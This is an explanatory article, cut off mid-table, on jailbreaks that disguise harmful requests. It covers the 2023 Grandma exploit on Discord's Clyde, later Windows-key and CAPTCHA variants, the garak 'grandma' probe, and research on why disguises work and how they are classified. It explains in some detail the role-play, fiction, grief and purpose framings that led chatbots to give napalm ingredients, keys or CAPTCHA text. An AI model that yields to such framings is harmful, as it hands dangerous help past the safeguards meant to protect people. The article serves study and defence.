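# Jailbreaks that disguise harmful requests: role-play, the Grandma jailbreak, and instructions placed in images

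## What guardrails are and what counts as a jailbreak

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude will answer questions on almost any subject, but their developers train them to refuse some requests. A guardrail is any measure, inside the model or around it, meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful output. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to produce output its guardrails are meant to prevent. Many jailbreaks disguise the request by wrapping it in a story, giving the chatbot a role, presenting the task as ordinary professional work, or putting the words in an image. The best-known case is the Grandma jailbreak of 2023, in which users asked a chatbot to play a dead grandmother.

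Metz (2023) reported an early example in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*. ChatGPT declined to explain lock-picking because it was illegal and could be used unlawfully, but sometimes explained it if the user first asked the chatbot to play a villain. The user wanted the same information both times and changed only the framing, meaning the story, role, purpose or authority that comes with a request.

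### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the model as a network of simple processing units. When the model makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between these units. Nobody programs the resulting abilities by hand or chooses them one by one. A model that has become good at continuing chemistry textbooks, crime novels and security manuals has also absorbed a fair amount about poisons, burglary and software flaws.

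During post-training, the next stage, developers train the model further on chosen examples so that it follows instructions instead of merely continuing a text. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* calls this step instruction fine-tuning. Post-training also includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes it as fine-tuning to prevent inappropriate responses. Refusal training changes how the model responds to a request but does not reliably erase what the model learned before. Successful jailbreaks are evidence of this, since no prompt can draw accurate instructions out of a model that is unable to produce them.

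A chatbot that refused whole subjects would be useless to historians, nurses and novelists. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. It also wants them to discuss violence when someone asks for factual, historical, educational or preventive reasons, leaving out operational detail. The model therefore has to judge a request partly by its wording and apparent purpose, both of which the user controls.

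The difficulty is greatest with dual-use information, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. Locksmiths need to know how to pick locks, and so do burglars. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the example of scanning a program's code for security flaws, which defenders do to repair them and attackers do to exploit them. For the riskier kinds of security work, Anthropic writes that only context separates legitimate cases from harmful ones, namely who is doing the work and with whose authorisation. A user can claim any context in a message, and the model usually cannot check it.

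### One request through a deployed system

Refusal training is one of several layers of guardrails. A customer who has lost the key to a filing cabinet might ask the chatbot on a hardware shop's website how to open it.

The shop has already written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that might limit the chatbot to household repairs and the shop's own products. The software adds the customer's message to this prompt and, as IBM explains, feeds both to the model as a single command. Before the model answers, a safety classifier may check the message. This separate, usually smaller AI system can block what it classifies as harmful, but the conversation may still continue. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which concerns one of the company's most capable models, a blocked request goes to an older model instead, and the user receives a notice.

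If the message passes, the model either answers or refuses, depending on its training. A classifier may then check the answer too. This second check matters especially for disguised requests, because an innocent-looking question can lead to an answer that is plainly harmful when read on its own.

The last layer reviews activity after it happens, partly because some patterns appear only across a long conversation or several conversations. At OpenAI, automated systems flag suspicious activity and trained staff assess the flagged conversations in context. The company can then close the account, though the user may appeal. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company keeps customer data from that model for 30 days to study and counter jailbreaks.

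A jailbreak therefore has to get past the input check, the refusal training and the output check in the same exchange. The system prompt is less of a barrier, although it may contain rules that the jailbreak must override. Log review happens too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it can prevent later ones. Products differ in how many of these layers they have. With an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, refusal training may be the only layer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the safeguards of such models are easier to remove.

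Security engineers call this layering defence-in-depth. A 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, on risk management, described it as a way to limit the damage when a single safeguard fails. For example, if each of three layers missed one harmful request in ten, and their mistakes were independent, only one request in a thousand would get through. Real layers are unlikely to be that independent, because a story that makes a request look harmless to the classifier may well do the same to the model. The 2026 edition of the report found that attacks had become harder but that users could still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

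### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, in which a third party's text hijacks a model that someone else is using. In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. The recruiter asked for nothing improper and is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is trying to get round the developer's rules.

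Both attacks exploit the fact that a language model receives instructions, quoted documents and a user's invented story as one run of text, and predicts the next token from all of it. A conventional database, by contrast, can keep commands separate from the data they operate on. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have the kind of complete fix that databases have.

Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. The software developer Simon Willison, who popularised the name "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking ("Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing", Willison, 2024). By his test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if an application joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. Two widely used catalogues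 of security threats, OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, nevertheless file jailbreaking under prompt injection, as the security firm Pillar Security points out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT‑6 Astra reports on the two separately. The distinction is also useful for images. A user who uploads an image containing a forbidden request is attempting a jailbreak, whereas it is prompt injection if words in a stranger's image on a web page take over the user's assistant.

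There is also disagreement over how much an attacker must achieve. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on one system of safety classifiers, defines jailbreak attempts by their aim of circumventing safeguards and extracting harmful information. In June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots as proof of having jailbroken Claude Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the screenshots did not show a jailbreak, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful assistance. Yet that same month, Anthropic used the word more broadly in its post on redeploying the model, applying the term "minor jailbreak" to techniques that unlock only requests very unlikely to be harmful.

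### Plain requests, disguised requests and optimised strings

Unlike a plain harmful request, which states what the user wants, a disguised request hides its purpose through its framing, its wording or the medium that carries it. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) reported that models were very likely to reject plain harmful queries, while jailbreak prompts often succeeded at a much higher rate. In its user study of 92 participants, even inexperienced ones managed to write working jailbreaks, though those who rated their own knowledge of the subject higher tended to do better.

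Machine-optimised strings have a different origin from disguised requests. Researchers had long known that tiny changes to an image, invisible to a person, could make an image-recognition system mislabel it. In the chatbot version, a program searches for characters that make a forbidden answer more likely. The resulting string may look like gibberish, and it works without a story. Making one takes technical skill and computing power, while anyone who can write ordinary language can disguise a request.

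A request counts as disguised here if a person could read it and work out what is really being requested, whether a person or a program wrote it. Programs can write fluent disguises too. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) mentions an automatic tool built on persuasion techniques from the social sciences that outperformed the algorithm-focused methods of its day.

### Success, error and breadth

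Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as its attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as having produced the forbidden output. In the hacking competition HackAPrompt, for example, contestants nearly always had to make a model print one fixed, harmless sentence. If 120 of 1,000 attempts produced the sentence, the attack success rate would be 12%. A simple text comparison can check for a fixed sentence, but with real harmful requests, a person or another model has to decide whether an answer contains anything usable.

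For that reason, subtracting the refusal rate from 100% does not necessarily give the jailbreak success rate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT‑5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, but some of those answers may have been vague or wrong.

The opposite error is a false refusal, when a system refuses or blocks a harmless request. For example, a security classifier might block a student's request for help with a bug in a homework program. Developers accept some false refusals on purpose. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. How much false refusals affect users varies a great deal between systems. The classifiers in *Constitutional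 Classifiers++* refused 0.05% of real traffic, or one request in 2,000, a figure that would include any correct refusals.

Jailbreaks also differ in breadth. A school library's chatbot, for example, might be forbidden to reveal quiz answers, write pupils' essays or give away the endings of novels. A trick that only gets it to reveal the ending of one novel is a narrow jailbreak, because it unlocks one specific behaviour. If the same trick made the chatbot drop all its rules, it would be a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

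Narrow jailbreaks are common. In June 2026, Anthropic said that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks, though it had reason to stress this because it was disputing a government order over the discovery of one. Universal jailbreaks are harder to find, but how much harder depends on the model and the test. The testers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* spent more than 1,700 hours without finding a single attack that got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an undefended model's. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* cites research by one of its authors that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques.

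### Why people attempt jailbreaks

The word "jailbreak" comes from getting around the restrictions on iPhones to install unapproved apps, and much of the early activity with chatbots had the same hobbyist spirit. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who were attacking chatbots in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. They included professors, security testers, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. They were mainly motivated by curiosity and fun, with some concern about the harm that chatbots might do. None said they wanted to cause harm, but the researchers had recruited people who shared their results openly, and acknowledged that interviewees were unlikely to confess to a crime. The study is good evidence that some people jailbreak chatbots for fun, but it can't show how common malicious jailbreaking is.

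Others jailbreak models for research. Red-teaming means authorised attempts to break a system's guardrails so that the weaknesses can be fixed, and developers sometimes give outsiders unusual access for it. OpenAI let the UK's AI Security Institute work with prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models without certain guardrails while the institute searched for universal jailbreaks.

People also use jailbreaks to get past refusals of harmless requests. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Metz that he had used one to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a college basketball tournament, which it had resisted doing. When a developer sets a wider safety margin, the chatbot refuses more harmless questions, and more people have a reason to look for a jailbreak.

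Some people use jailbreaks because they want the harmful output. AI Frontiers reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in offensive hacking. They may type the same prompt that a hobbyist posted for fun, so developers have to respond to the same behaviour in two ways. In 2023 OpenAI told Metz that it encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they found. It also said it would warn or suspend users who kept sending prompts that broke its policies, and might ban them.

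## The Grandma jailbreak of 2023

In April 2023, people online shared a screenshot of a conversation with Clyde, a chatbot on the messaging platform Discord. Someone had asked Clyde to play their dead grandmother, who had supposedly worked at a napalm factory and used to talk about the work at bedtime. Clyde played the role, and its answer included ingredients for napalm. The trick became known as the "grandma exploit".

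### The screenshot and who posted it

Clyde began as a simple automated helper that responded to commands and told users when they had made an error. In March 2023, Discord (2023) announced a version that could hold conversations "using OpenAI technology". It was a free public experiment on a limited number of servers, the separate communities that make up Discord. Members of those servers could type Clyde's name in a channel and get an answer that everyone there could see. Discord did not name the model in its announcement, and outsiders could not see what system prompt or output checks the company had added. The screenshot therefore shows that nothing stopped the answer, but not which layer of guardrails failed.

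The most detailed account from the time is Kotaku's *People Are Using A ‘Grandma Exploit’ To Break AI*. It credits the screenshot to Annie, the administrator of a server on the social network Mastodon. Kotaku refers to the person chatting with Clyde only as "a user", so Annie may have had the conversation herself or shared someone else's.

The exact date of the conversation is also unknown. Gizmodo Australia ran the same article with two embedded tweets from April 19, 2023. In one, the poster offers a rival to "your Grandma Exploit", so the trick had its name by that day. It can't have been more than a few weeks old, because the conversational Clyde had only existed since March. Metz had reported on April 8 that jailbreaking was an established hobby.

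It is also not known whether Clyde's answer was accurate. Kotaku left out the ingredients and warned readers not to experiment, but did not report that anyone with relevant knowledge had checked them. A language model can write a fluent recipe that has the wrong quantities or lacks a step. The screenshot is good evidence that Clyde failed to refuse, but much weaker evidence that it gave anybody usable help. Screenshots are also easy to edit, although other users posted similar results that week, which makes a fake less likely.

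Later summaries were less careful. The OECD's *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'* is an entry in its AI incident monitor, with AI-generated text that does not represent the organisation's official views. It includes methamphetamine among the things Clyde explained, which neither Kotaku nor Gizmodo Australia mentions. It also classifies the case as an incident rather than a hazard, on the grounds that spreading dangerous knowledge is already a harm, but that is true only if the instructions were correct. The entry also calls the trick prompt injection, although it was a jailbreak.

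### What OpenAI and Discord did

The April articles in Kotaku and Gizmodo Australia quote neither company. *ChatGPT ‘grandma exploit’ gives users free keys for Windows 11* (Cuthbertson, 2023), published in The Independent on June 19, reported that OpenAI had since fixed the loophole. But the only OpenAI statement in the article comes from an April blog post about safety in general, which promised more caution with more capable models. In August, a Deseret News editorial that cited The Independent said OpenAI itself "claims" to have fixed the loophole. OpenAI may well have changed its models in those months, but neither the Independent article nor the editorial explains what it changed or when, and later versions of the trick continued to work.

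Discord withdrew Clyde before the end of the year, after announcing on its support pages in November that users would lose access to the chatbot by December 1. Engadget's *Discord is already killing Clyde, its experimental OpenAI chatbot* (2023) found no stated reason for the decision, but mentioned screenshots, occasionally posted on Reddit, of users easily coaxing Clyde into vile language. Gizmodo (2023) pointed out that Discord had always called the feature experimental. The company might have closed it over safety, cost or lack of interest, and blaming a screenshot from seven months earlier would be a guess.

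### How the request was framed

The user gave Clyde the role of a grandmother who had worked as a chemical engineer. She would know the process, so a detailed answer fitted the character, while a refusal would have meant dropping the act. The user also claimed to miss her, which invited a comforting reply and suggested an innocent motive, since a grieving grandchild presumably wants to hear a familiar voice rather than learn about weapons.

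The bedtime story made the answer a fond reminiscence for somebody falling asleep, which does not look much like a set of instructions even if it contains the same information. The user never asked outright how to make anything, and mentioned the dangerous subject only as something the grandmother used to talk about.

Clyde kept to this framing throughout its reply. It wrote affectionately, called the work hazardous, and ended by sending the grandchild off to sleep. The warnings were part of the role-play and made no practical difference, because the reply also included the ingredients.

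Users had been assigning roles to chatbots for months, most famously with the "Do Anything Now" prompts, which told ChatGPT to act as an AI without rules. Unlike these prompts, the grandmother request did not mention rules, and a quick reader might have taken it for sad but harmless make-believe.

### Other stories, same week

Other users were getting similar results that week without any appeal to grief, so sympathy may not explain why the trick worked. One of them, Liam Galvin, wrote on April 19 that the trick had not worked for him on ChatGPT at first, but that adding more layers of abstraction helped. In the version that Kotaku describes, the user asked ChatGPT for a film script in which a grandmother gets her grandson to sleep by reciting the source code of malware for the Linux operating system. This version keeps the grandmother and the bedtime setting, but the user poses as a screenwriter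 instead of a mourner. Kotaku does not report whether the code would have run.

Another version left out the grandmother and kept only the fiction and a show of good intentions. A user asked Clyde for an episode of the cartoon *Rick and Morty* in which the two heroes make napalm. Clyde refused, citing violence, harm and illegal activity. A user called GiornoPizza then specified that the characters would discourage others from doing the same, and Clyde wrote the episode.

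Each of these results comes from a single conversation that somebody chose to post. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same request may fail once and succeed on the next attempt, and people rarely post the refusals. The examples are enough to show that grief was not necessary, but not how much it helped when a prompt included it.

### The Windows keys

In June, people used the trick to request software product keys. Hackread's *ChatGPT tricked into generating Windows 10 and Windows 11 keys* traces this version to June 17, when a Twitter user with the handle @immasiddtweets claimed to have obtained Windows keys from ChatGPT. According to TechSpot, a direct request for a key would not have worked. The user asked ChatGPT to act as a late grandmother who read out Windows keys at bedtime. It supplied five, offered condolences and said it hoped the keys would help the user relax.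 Google's chatbot Bard also produced keys.

Reports about Microsoft's own chatbot, Bing, conflicted. Hackread collected tweets from people who said the trick had worked on Bing too, but it also reported that journalists who tried it got no keys, only advice about piracy and buying from legitimate sources. Both accounts could be true, because the users may have worded their requests differently or used Bing at different times.

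Unlike the napalm recipe, a product key is easy to test. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT can now generate working Windows 11 keys for free* reported that the user posted a picture of Windows accepting one, and Cuthbertson also described the keys as working. But they were generic keys, which let a person install or upgrade Windows without unlocking all its features. TechSpot reported that they apparently could not activate the system and had probably come from the open web. If so, ChatGPT had only repeated keys that anyone could have looked up, and the breach was less serious than it first appeared.

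In April, a user had already got ChatGPT to produce Windows 95 licence keys without telling it a sad story. The user asked only for strings of characters that fit the keys' format, which is simple and well known.

OpenAI seems to have responded to the June version as well, though the evidence is again thin. Mein-MMO's *A man installed Windows by asking ChatGPT for a key* said only that the company had "apparently" fixed the trick. Hackread mentioned robust measures at both ChatGPT and Bard but didn't describe any.

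### The CAPTCHA in the locket

In October 2023, Denis Shiryaev, who ran the AI company Neural.love, combined the dead grandmother story with a picture to see whether Bing Chat would read a CAPTCHA. CAPTCHAs are puzzles of distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs, and chatbots commonly refuse to solve them. Digital Trends reproduced his post, dated October 1.

Shiryaev first uploaded a CAPTCHA and asked what the text was. Bing Chat identified the image as a CAPTCHA, explained what such puzzles are for and declined. He then pasted the same puzzle onto a photograph of hands holding a locket and wrote that his grandmother had recently died, that the necklace was his only memory of her, and that the writing was their private code. Bing Chat offered its condolences and read out the letters. Dark Reading's *Bing Chat LLM Tricked Into Circumventing CAPTCHA Filter* (2023)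 gives both the text in the image and the chatbot's answer, and they match.

The output in this case was undoubtedly correct. The model could read the puzzle from the start, but it refused on the first attempt and complied on the second.

It is less clear why the response changed, because Shiryaev altered the picture and the message together. The locket may have made the puzzle harder to recognise as a CAPTCHA, in which case the story hardly mattered, or the story may have led the model to read a CAPTCHA it still recognised. To separate the two effects, he would have had to send the locket with the original plain question and the bare CAPTCHA with the story, preferably several times each. His post described the method as a mixture of visual and prompt engineering, which suggests he thought the picture contributed.

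The framing was also simpler than in April. Shiryaev posed as a mourner asking for a small favour, with no bedtime story and no role for Bing Chat to play. The image contained the material he wanted the chatbot to read, and both the message and the locket around that material helped misrepresent what it was.

Hackaday's *Social Engineering Chatbots With Sad-Sob Stories, For Fun And Profit* (October 5, 2023) expressed interest in seeing the result replicated and acknowledged that Microsoft might already have patched it. Dark Reading's report the day before included no comment from Microsoft. There was almost no direct harm, since Shiryaev could have read the six letters himself, and one Hackaday reader reported that an ordinary online text-extraction tool could read the image too. Other readers argued about whether it would matter at scale. A program that sent a chatbot thousands of these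 puzzles could open thousands of accounts.

### Later models

The security company CyberArk revisited the exploit in June 2024. In *Operation Grandma*, Shimony and Dvash (2024) described trying it on a chatbot that Israel's Ministry of Labor had set up to answer questions about employment law. They asked how to encrypt the files on a computer, which ransomware does, but so do many legitimate programs. The chatbot replied that the service was only available between 17:00 and 09:00. They then told it about a grandmother who used to lull them to sleep with tales of such code, and it wrote some. It later also wrote a basic keylogger, a program that records everything typed on a computer.

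Shimony and Dvash took the chatbot's first reply, a message about opening hours, as a sign that the model had some safety training. But it could equally have been a stock response to any off-topic question. In that case, the story bypassed a limit on topics more than a refusal of a harmful request. Shimony and Dvash did not know which model the ministry used, and they acknowledged that the code was poor.

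Their results with better-known chatbots are more informative. They found the original request "a bit unstable" by mid-2024, which suggests that it still worked some of the time. A modified version with added persuasion succeeded with ChatGPT, by then running on OpenAI's GPT‑4o, and with Microsoft's Copilot. They also listed Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama 3 and Mistral's Mixtral as vulnerable, and said that only Anthropic's Claude appeared to resist. Since they gave no number of attempts for any model, their list can't be used to rank the models. But the results make it hard to believe that developers had fixed the underlying weakness in 2023, even if they had trained their models to recognise the original wording.

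The Windows version also fooled GPT‑4o, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT falls for a "dead grandma" scam*, an undated article probably from mid-2025. The user first let the chatbot find out that their grandmother had died, received several sentences of sympathy, and only then mentioned a fond memory of her reading Windows 7 keys aloud. ChatGPT called the memory touching and composed a lullaby with keys in it. People in the Reddit thread where the screenshot appeared said the keys did not work.

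That outcome is weak evidence of how GPT‑4o would have treated the napalm request. A developer has much more reason to train a model against giving out weapons recipes than licence keys for an operating system that Microsoft no longer supports, and a model can easily refuse one and provide the other. GPT‑4o is also several generations older than OpenAI's current models.

### How it became the standard example

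The case became famous largely because it is easy to retell. People can see what the user did and why it should not have worked without knowing anything about language models, and the mismatch between a kindly grandmother and napalm is funny. Kotaku's writer admitted that it was hard not to laugh. In its argument about regulating AI, the Deseret News editorial used what it called "the evil grandma trick" to ask whether developers could ever close every loophole.

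Cuthbertson and the Deseret News wrongly attributed the napalm answer to ChatGPT, as did Shimony and Dvash in a caption to the Mastodon screenshot. The chatbot in the screenshot was Clyde, a short-lived experiment by a company other than OpenAI. Readers who know the story only from such accounts will probably think that OpenAI's own product gave the answer, under whatever guardrails OpenAI had at the time.

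Security testers have turned the joke into a routine check. The open-source program garak, which scans language models for weaknesses, has a module called "grandma" that combines role-play with an emotional appeal. One of its tests tries to get the model to produce ethnic slurs as a way of remembering a grandmother. A more general version lets the tester insert any forbidden request. Its documentation gives the example of a grandmother who sang the security clearance codes of Gul Dukat, a villain from *Star Trek*.

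## Why disguises work and how techniques are classified

The grandmother story kept working in altered forms long after developers had seen the original, which suggests that the weakness lies in how models learn to refuse. Three months after the Clyde screenshot spread, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *Jailbroken* that safety training fails in two ways, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, terms researchers still use.

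### Competing objectives

Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A prompt creates competing objectives when it sets these aims against one another. Suppose a school library's chatbot must not reveal how novels end, and a pupil asks it to write a fictional detective's diary entry for the evening after the case is solved. What the model has learned about diaries and about following instructions pushes it towards naming the culprit, while the rule on spoilers pushes it towards leaving the name out. The result depends on how strongly training reinforced each tendency and how firmly the prompt asks for a complete entry.

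Wei and colleagues thought the conflict occurred word by word. A model chooses each token based on what it has already written, and a refusal normally comes in the first few words. If harmless-looking instructions about form make those words unlikely, the model begins to answer, and it is then much more likely to continue than to switch to a refusal. To test this, they gave GPT‑4 style rules that excluded the usual refusal phrases, and it answered 8 of 32 harmful prompts. When they reversed the rules to encourage such phrases, it answered none.

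They also argued that making the model bigger would not remove the conflict. The method used to train GPT‑4's predecessors rewards the model for answers that people prefer, but reduces that reward as the model's predictions move away from those of the original text-predicting model. Safety training is therefore always balanced against what the model learned before.

Claiming a good purpose exploits the same tension. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classifies requests made "for research" or "for educational purposes" under competing objectives, because the stated purpose strengthens the case for helping.

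### Mismatched generalisation

Mismatched generalisation means that a model's abilities extend to a form of request that its refusals don't cover. The library might have trained its chatbot to refuse spoilers using a few thousand examples, nearly all of them plain questions in English. If a pupil then asks for the ending in Latin verse, the model understands the request because it learned Latin in its earlier training, but its refusal training included nothing similar.

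Wei and colleagues rewrote harmful prompts in a standard computer encoding, and GPT‑4 answered 34% of them. The weaker GPT‑3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, but it was no better at refusing. The researchers marked 91% of its responses as unclear, mostly because the model could not make sense of the input.

Good behaviour on plain requests is still a poor guide to behaviour on disguised ones. In *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), two small recent models without added defences gave harmful help on 3.7% and 2.5% of plainly harmful prompts. Across nine jailbreak methods, the average success rate against an undefended system was 34%. The prompts came from different collections, which may explain some of the difference but is unlikely to explain most of it.

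The two failures often occur together. The strongest single technique in 2023 combined several simple ones and succeeded on 94% of the prompts with GPT‑4 and 81% with Claude v1.3. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) attribute the success of harmful requests in verse to a style unlike ordinary prose. They think their later attack, which hid requests in short stories, added a fictional frame and an analytical task that competed with the model's refusals.

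*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, by Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues at the University of Granada (2025), adds another weakness, lack of robustness. In this taxonomy, competing objectives occur where helpful and harmful answers overlap, and mismatched generalisation occurs on subjects the safety examples don't cover. Lack of robustness occurs on subjects they do cover, but so thinly that a small change of wording can get the model to answer.

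These explanations are all inferred from the models' behaviour. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training data of GPT‑4 or Claude, and acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. They also counted any on-topic answer as a successful jailbreak, without checking its accuracy.

### When the framing is true

Better training could reduce both failures, but it could not supply information that the message lacks. A novelist plotting a poisoning, a nurse checking a prescription and somebody who intends harm might all ask which common medicines are dangerous together. Suppose 1,000 people ask this in exactly the same words and one of them means harm. No analysis of the wording can identify that person, so a chatbot can't avoid helping them without failing the other 999. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, a survey by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), lists this kind of ambiguity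 about intent among the causes of jailbreaks.

Developers can make a model refuse a whole type of framing. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and it resisted every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried. It also refused a harmless control request placed in the same role-play prompts. The training did not make the model safe in general, since at least one other technique worked for each of the 32 harmful prompts. More recently, two of the defences that Mia and colleagues tested blocked every harmful prompt in one collection and all 250 harmless ones.

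Refusals turn away more legitimate users in some subjects than in others. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) suggests that misuse may be easier to defend against when few legitimate requests resemble it. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for help with a biological weapon, but many have one to ask for help with computer security.

Developers can also judge a request by what the answer would contain instead of who might be asking. OpenAI's policy of discussing violence without operational detail does this. It suits the novelist, whose scene doesn't need exact doses, much better than it suits the nurse.

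### Do more capable models resist better?

A more capable model might see through a disguise that fools a weaker one. But it can also understand more kinds of disguised request, as GPT‑4 did with encoded text. Researchers have found evidence for both effects, and results also depend on whether they compare models by ability or size.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) makes the strongest case that greater capability protects a model from jailbreaks. Language models played the attacker, and their success depended on how far their ability exceeded the target's. The researchers measured ability by p, the share of questions a model answers correctly on a broad knowledge test, and converted p to logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's. If the attacker scores 80% (a logit of 1.39) and the target scores 60% (0.41),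 the gap is 0.98. If a new version of the target also scores 80%, the gap falls to zero and the predicted success rate also falls. The study concludes that, if the trend holds, human red-teamers will become less effective once models surpass them.

Harmful requests written as poems, however, succeed more often against larger models, at least within some model families. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT‑5 gave unsafe answers to two of 20 handwritten poems (10%), GPT‑5 mini to one (5%) and GPT‑5 nano, the smallest, to none. That sample is small, but the three models ranked in the same order on 1,200 machine-written poems, with unsafe answers to 6.1%, 3.7% and 1.5%. Suggested explanations are that small models can't work out the request in the poem, or that they tend to refuse anything unusual. When the same team,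 Bisconti and colleagues, hid requests in stories, they found no substantial effect of size across 26 models.

Comparing models by size alone does not settle whether larger ones resist jailbreaks better. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that larger models tended to be more robust (a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success). But it covered only seven models, and if size had no effect, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in eight. *JailBound* (2026) found that in each of three model families, a mid-sized model was more vulnerable than both smaller and larger ones. One possible explanation is that small models fail to interpret the disguised request, mid-sized models interpret it, and the largest also detect the disguise, but the study did not test this.

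A developer's work on safeguards seems to affect a model's robustness more than the model's size or capability does. AISI ran a public competition in which people attacked a range of models, and compared the results with the models' scores on a test of hard science questions. Capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies's talk on AISI's work, *State of Jailbreaks*, described the same data as a positive but undramatic trend. AISI attributes the larger improvements it has seen to developers' efforts to build and test defences. The poetry results fit this account, because a model's provider predicted its vulnerability better than its size did. Putting requests into verse raised the rate of unsafe answers by 3 percentage points for Anthropic's models and by 62 for DeepSeek's.

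*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger models were not consistently more robust without explicit safety training, but learned more from each example when they received it. A more capable model may therefore be easier to protect but no safer by default. It is also more useful to an attacker once jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the strongest Claude models tested lost much less of their ability under a jailbreak than weaker ones did.

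### Sorting by harm, by access and by technique

Researchers have classified jailbreaks in several ways, each suited to a different purpose. Harm classes group jailbreaks by what the output could be used for, such as weapons, fraud or invasion of privacy. They show a developer which subjects have the weakest protection. In the larger set of poems, verse raised the share of unsafe answers from 8% to 53% for privacy, but only from 12% to 37% for sexual content. Davies said that his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Harm classes do not describe how the disguise works, and a developer needs a separate severity scale to judge how serious a particular successful jailbreak is.

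Access-based classes group attacks by what the attacker must be able to reach. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, while a white-box attacker can also inspect or change the model's internal workings. Mia and colleagues sorted 116 attacks this way and subdivided the black-box attacks by point of entry, which can be the user's message, the model's planning, its tools, its stored memory or another AI agent. This classification helps establish who could carry out an attack and whether keeping the model's internals secret would prevent it. It does little to distinguish disguised requests from each other, since nearly all of them need only a chat window.

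It is natural to compare disguises by technique, but researchers define technique differently. Peláez-González and colleagues sort attacks by the weakness in training that they exploit, with a "mixed" class for attacks that exploit more than one. Identifying the weakness can suggest a remedy, but it requires guessing at causes inside the model. Chen and colleagues sort attacks by how the attacker builds the prompt, for example from a template, with the help of another language model or by altering an image. The way a prompt was built is easier to observe, though two prompts from the same template may succeed for different reasons.

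*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) focuses on persuasion and lists 40 techniques from social science, grouped into 13 strategies. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) uses a shorter list of labels, with separate entries for role-play, fiction, educational purpose and flattery.

### The Sapienza taxonomy

In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues at Sapienza University of Rome tried to merge the existing lists into one. They objected to classifying by harm because the harmful content in a long conversation may appear only at the end, after a series of innocent-looking steps. Their taxonomy has seven families with two further levels of detail, and they refined it using data from their own red-teaming exercise.

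The 48 participants, all from a master's course, each had two hours to attack Minerva‑7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. Most of them wrote in Italian. The nine tasks ranged from drawing out ethnic bias or physically dangerous information to making the model reveal a secret word. The participants produced 1,364 conversations, with about three adversarial prompts each. The researchers labelled the conversations by hand and counted 185 (13.6%) as successful.

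The table gives the results for the seven families and two extra categories. A conversation can count towards several families.

| Family | What the user does | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Gives the model a role, or sets the request in a story, game or research project | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
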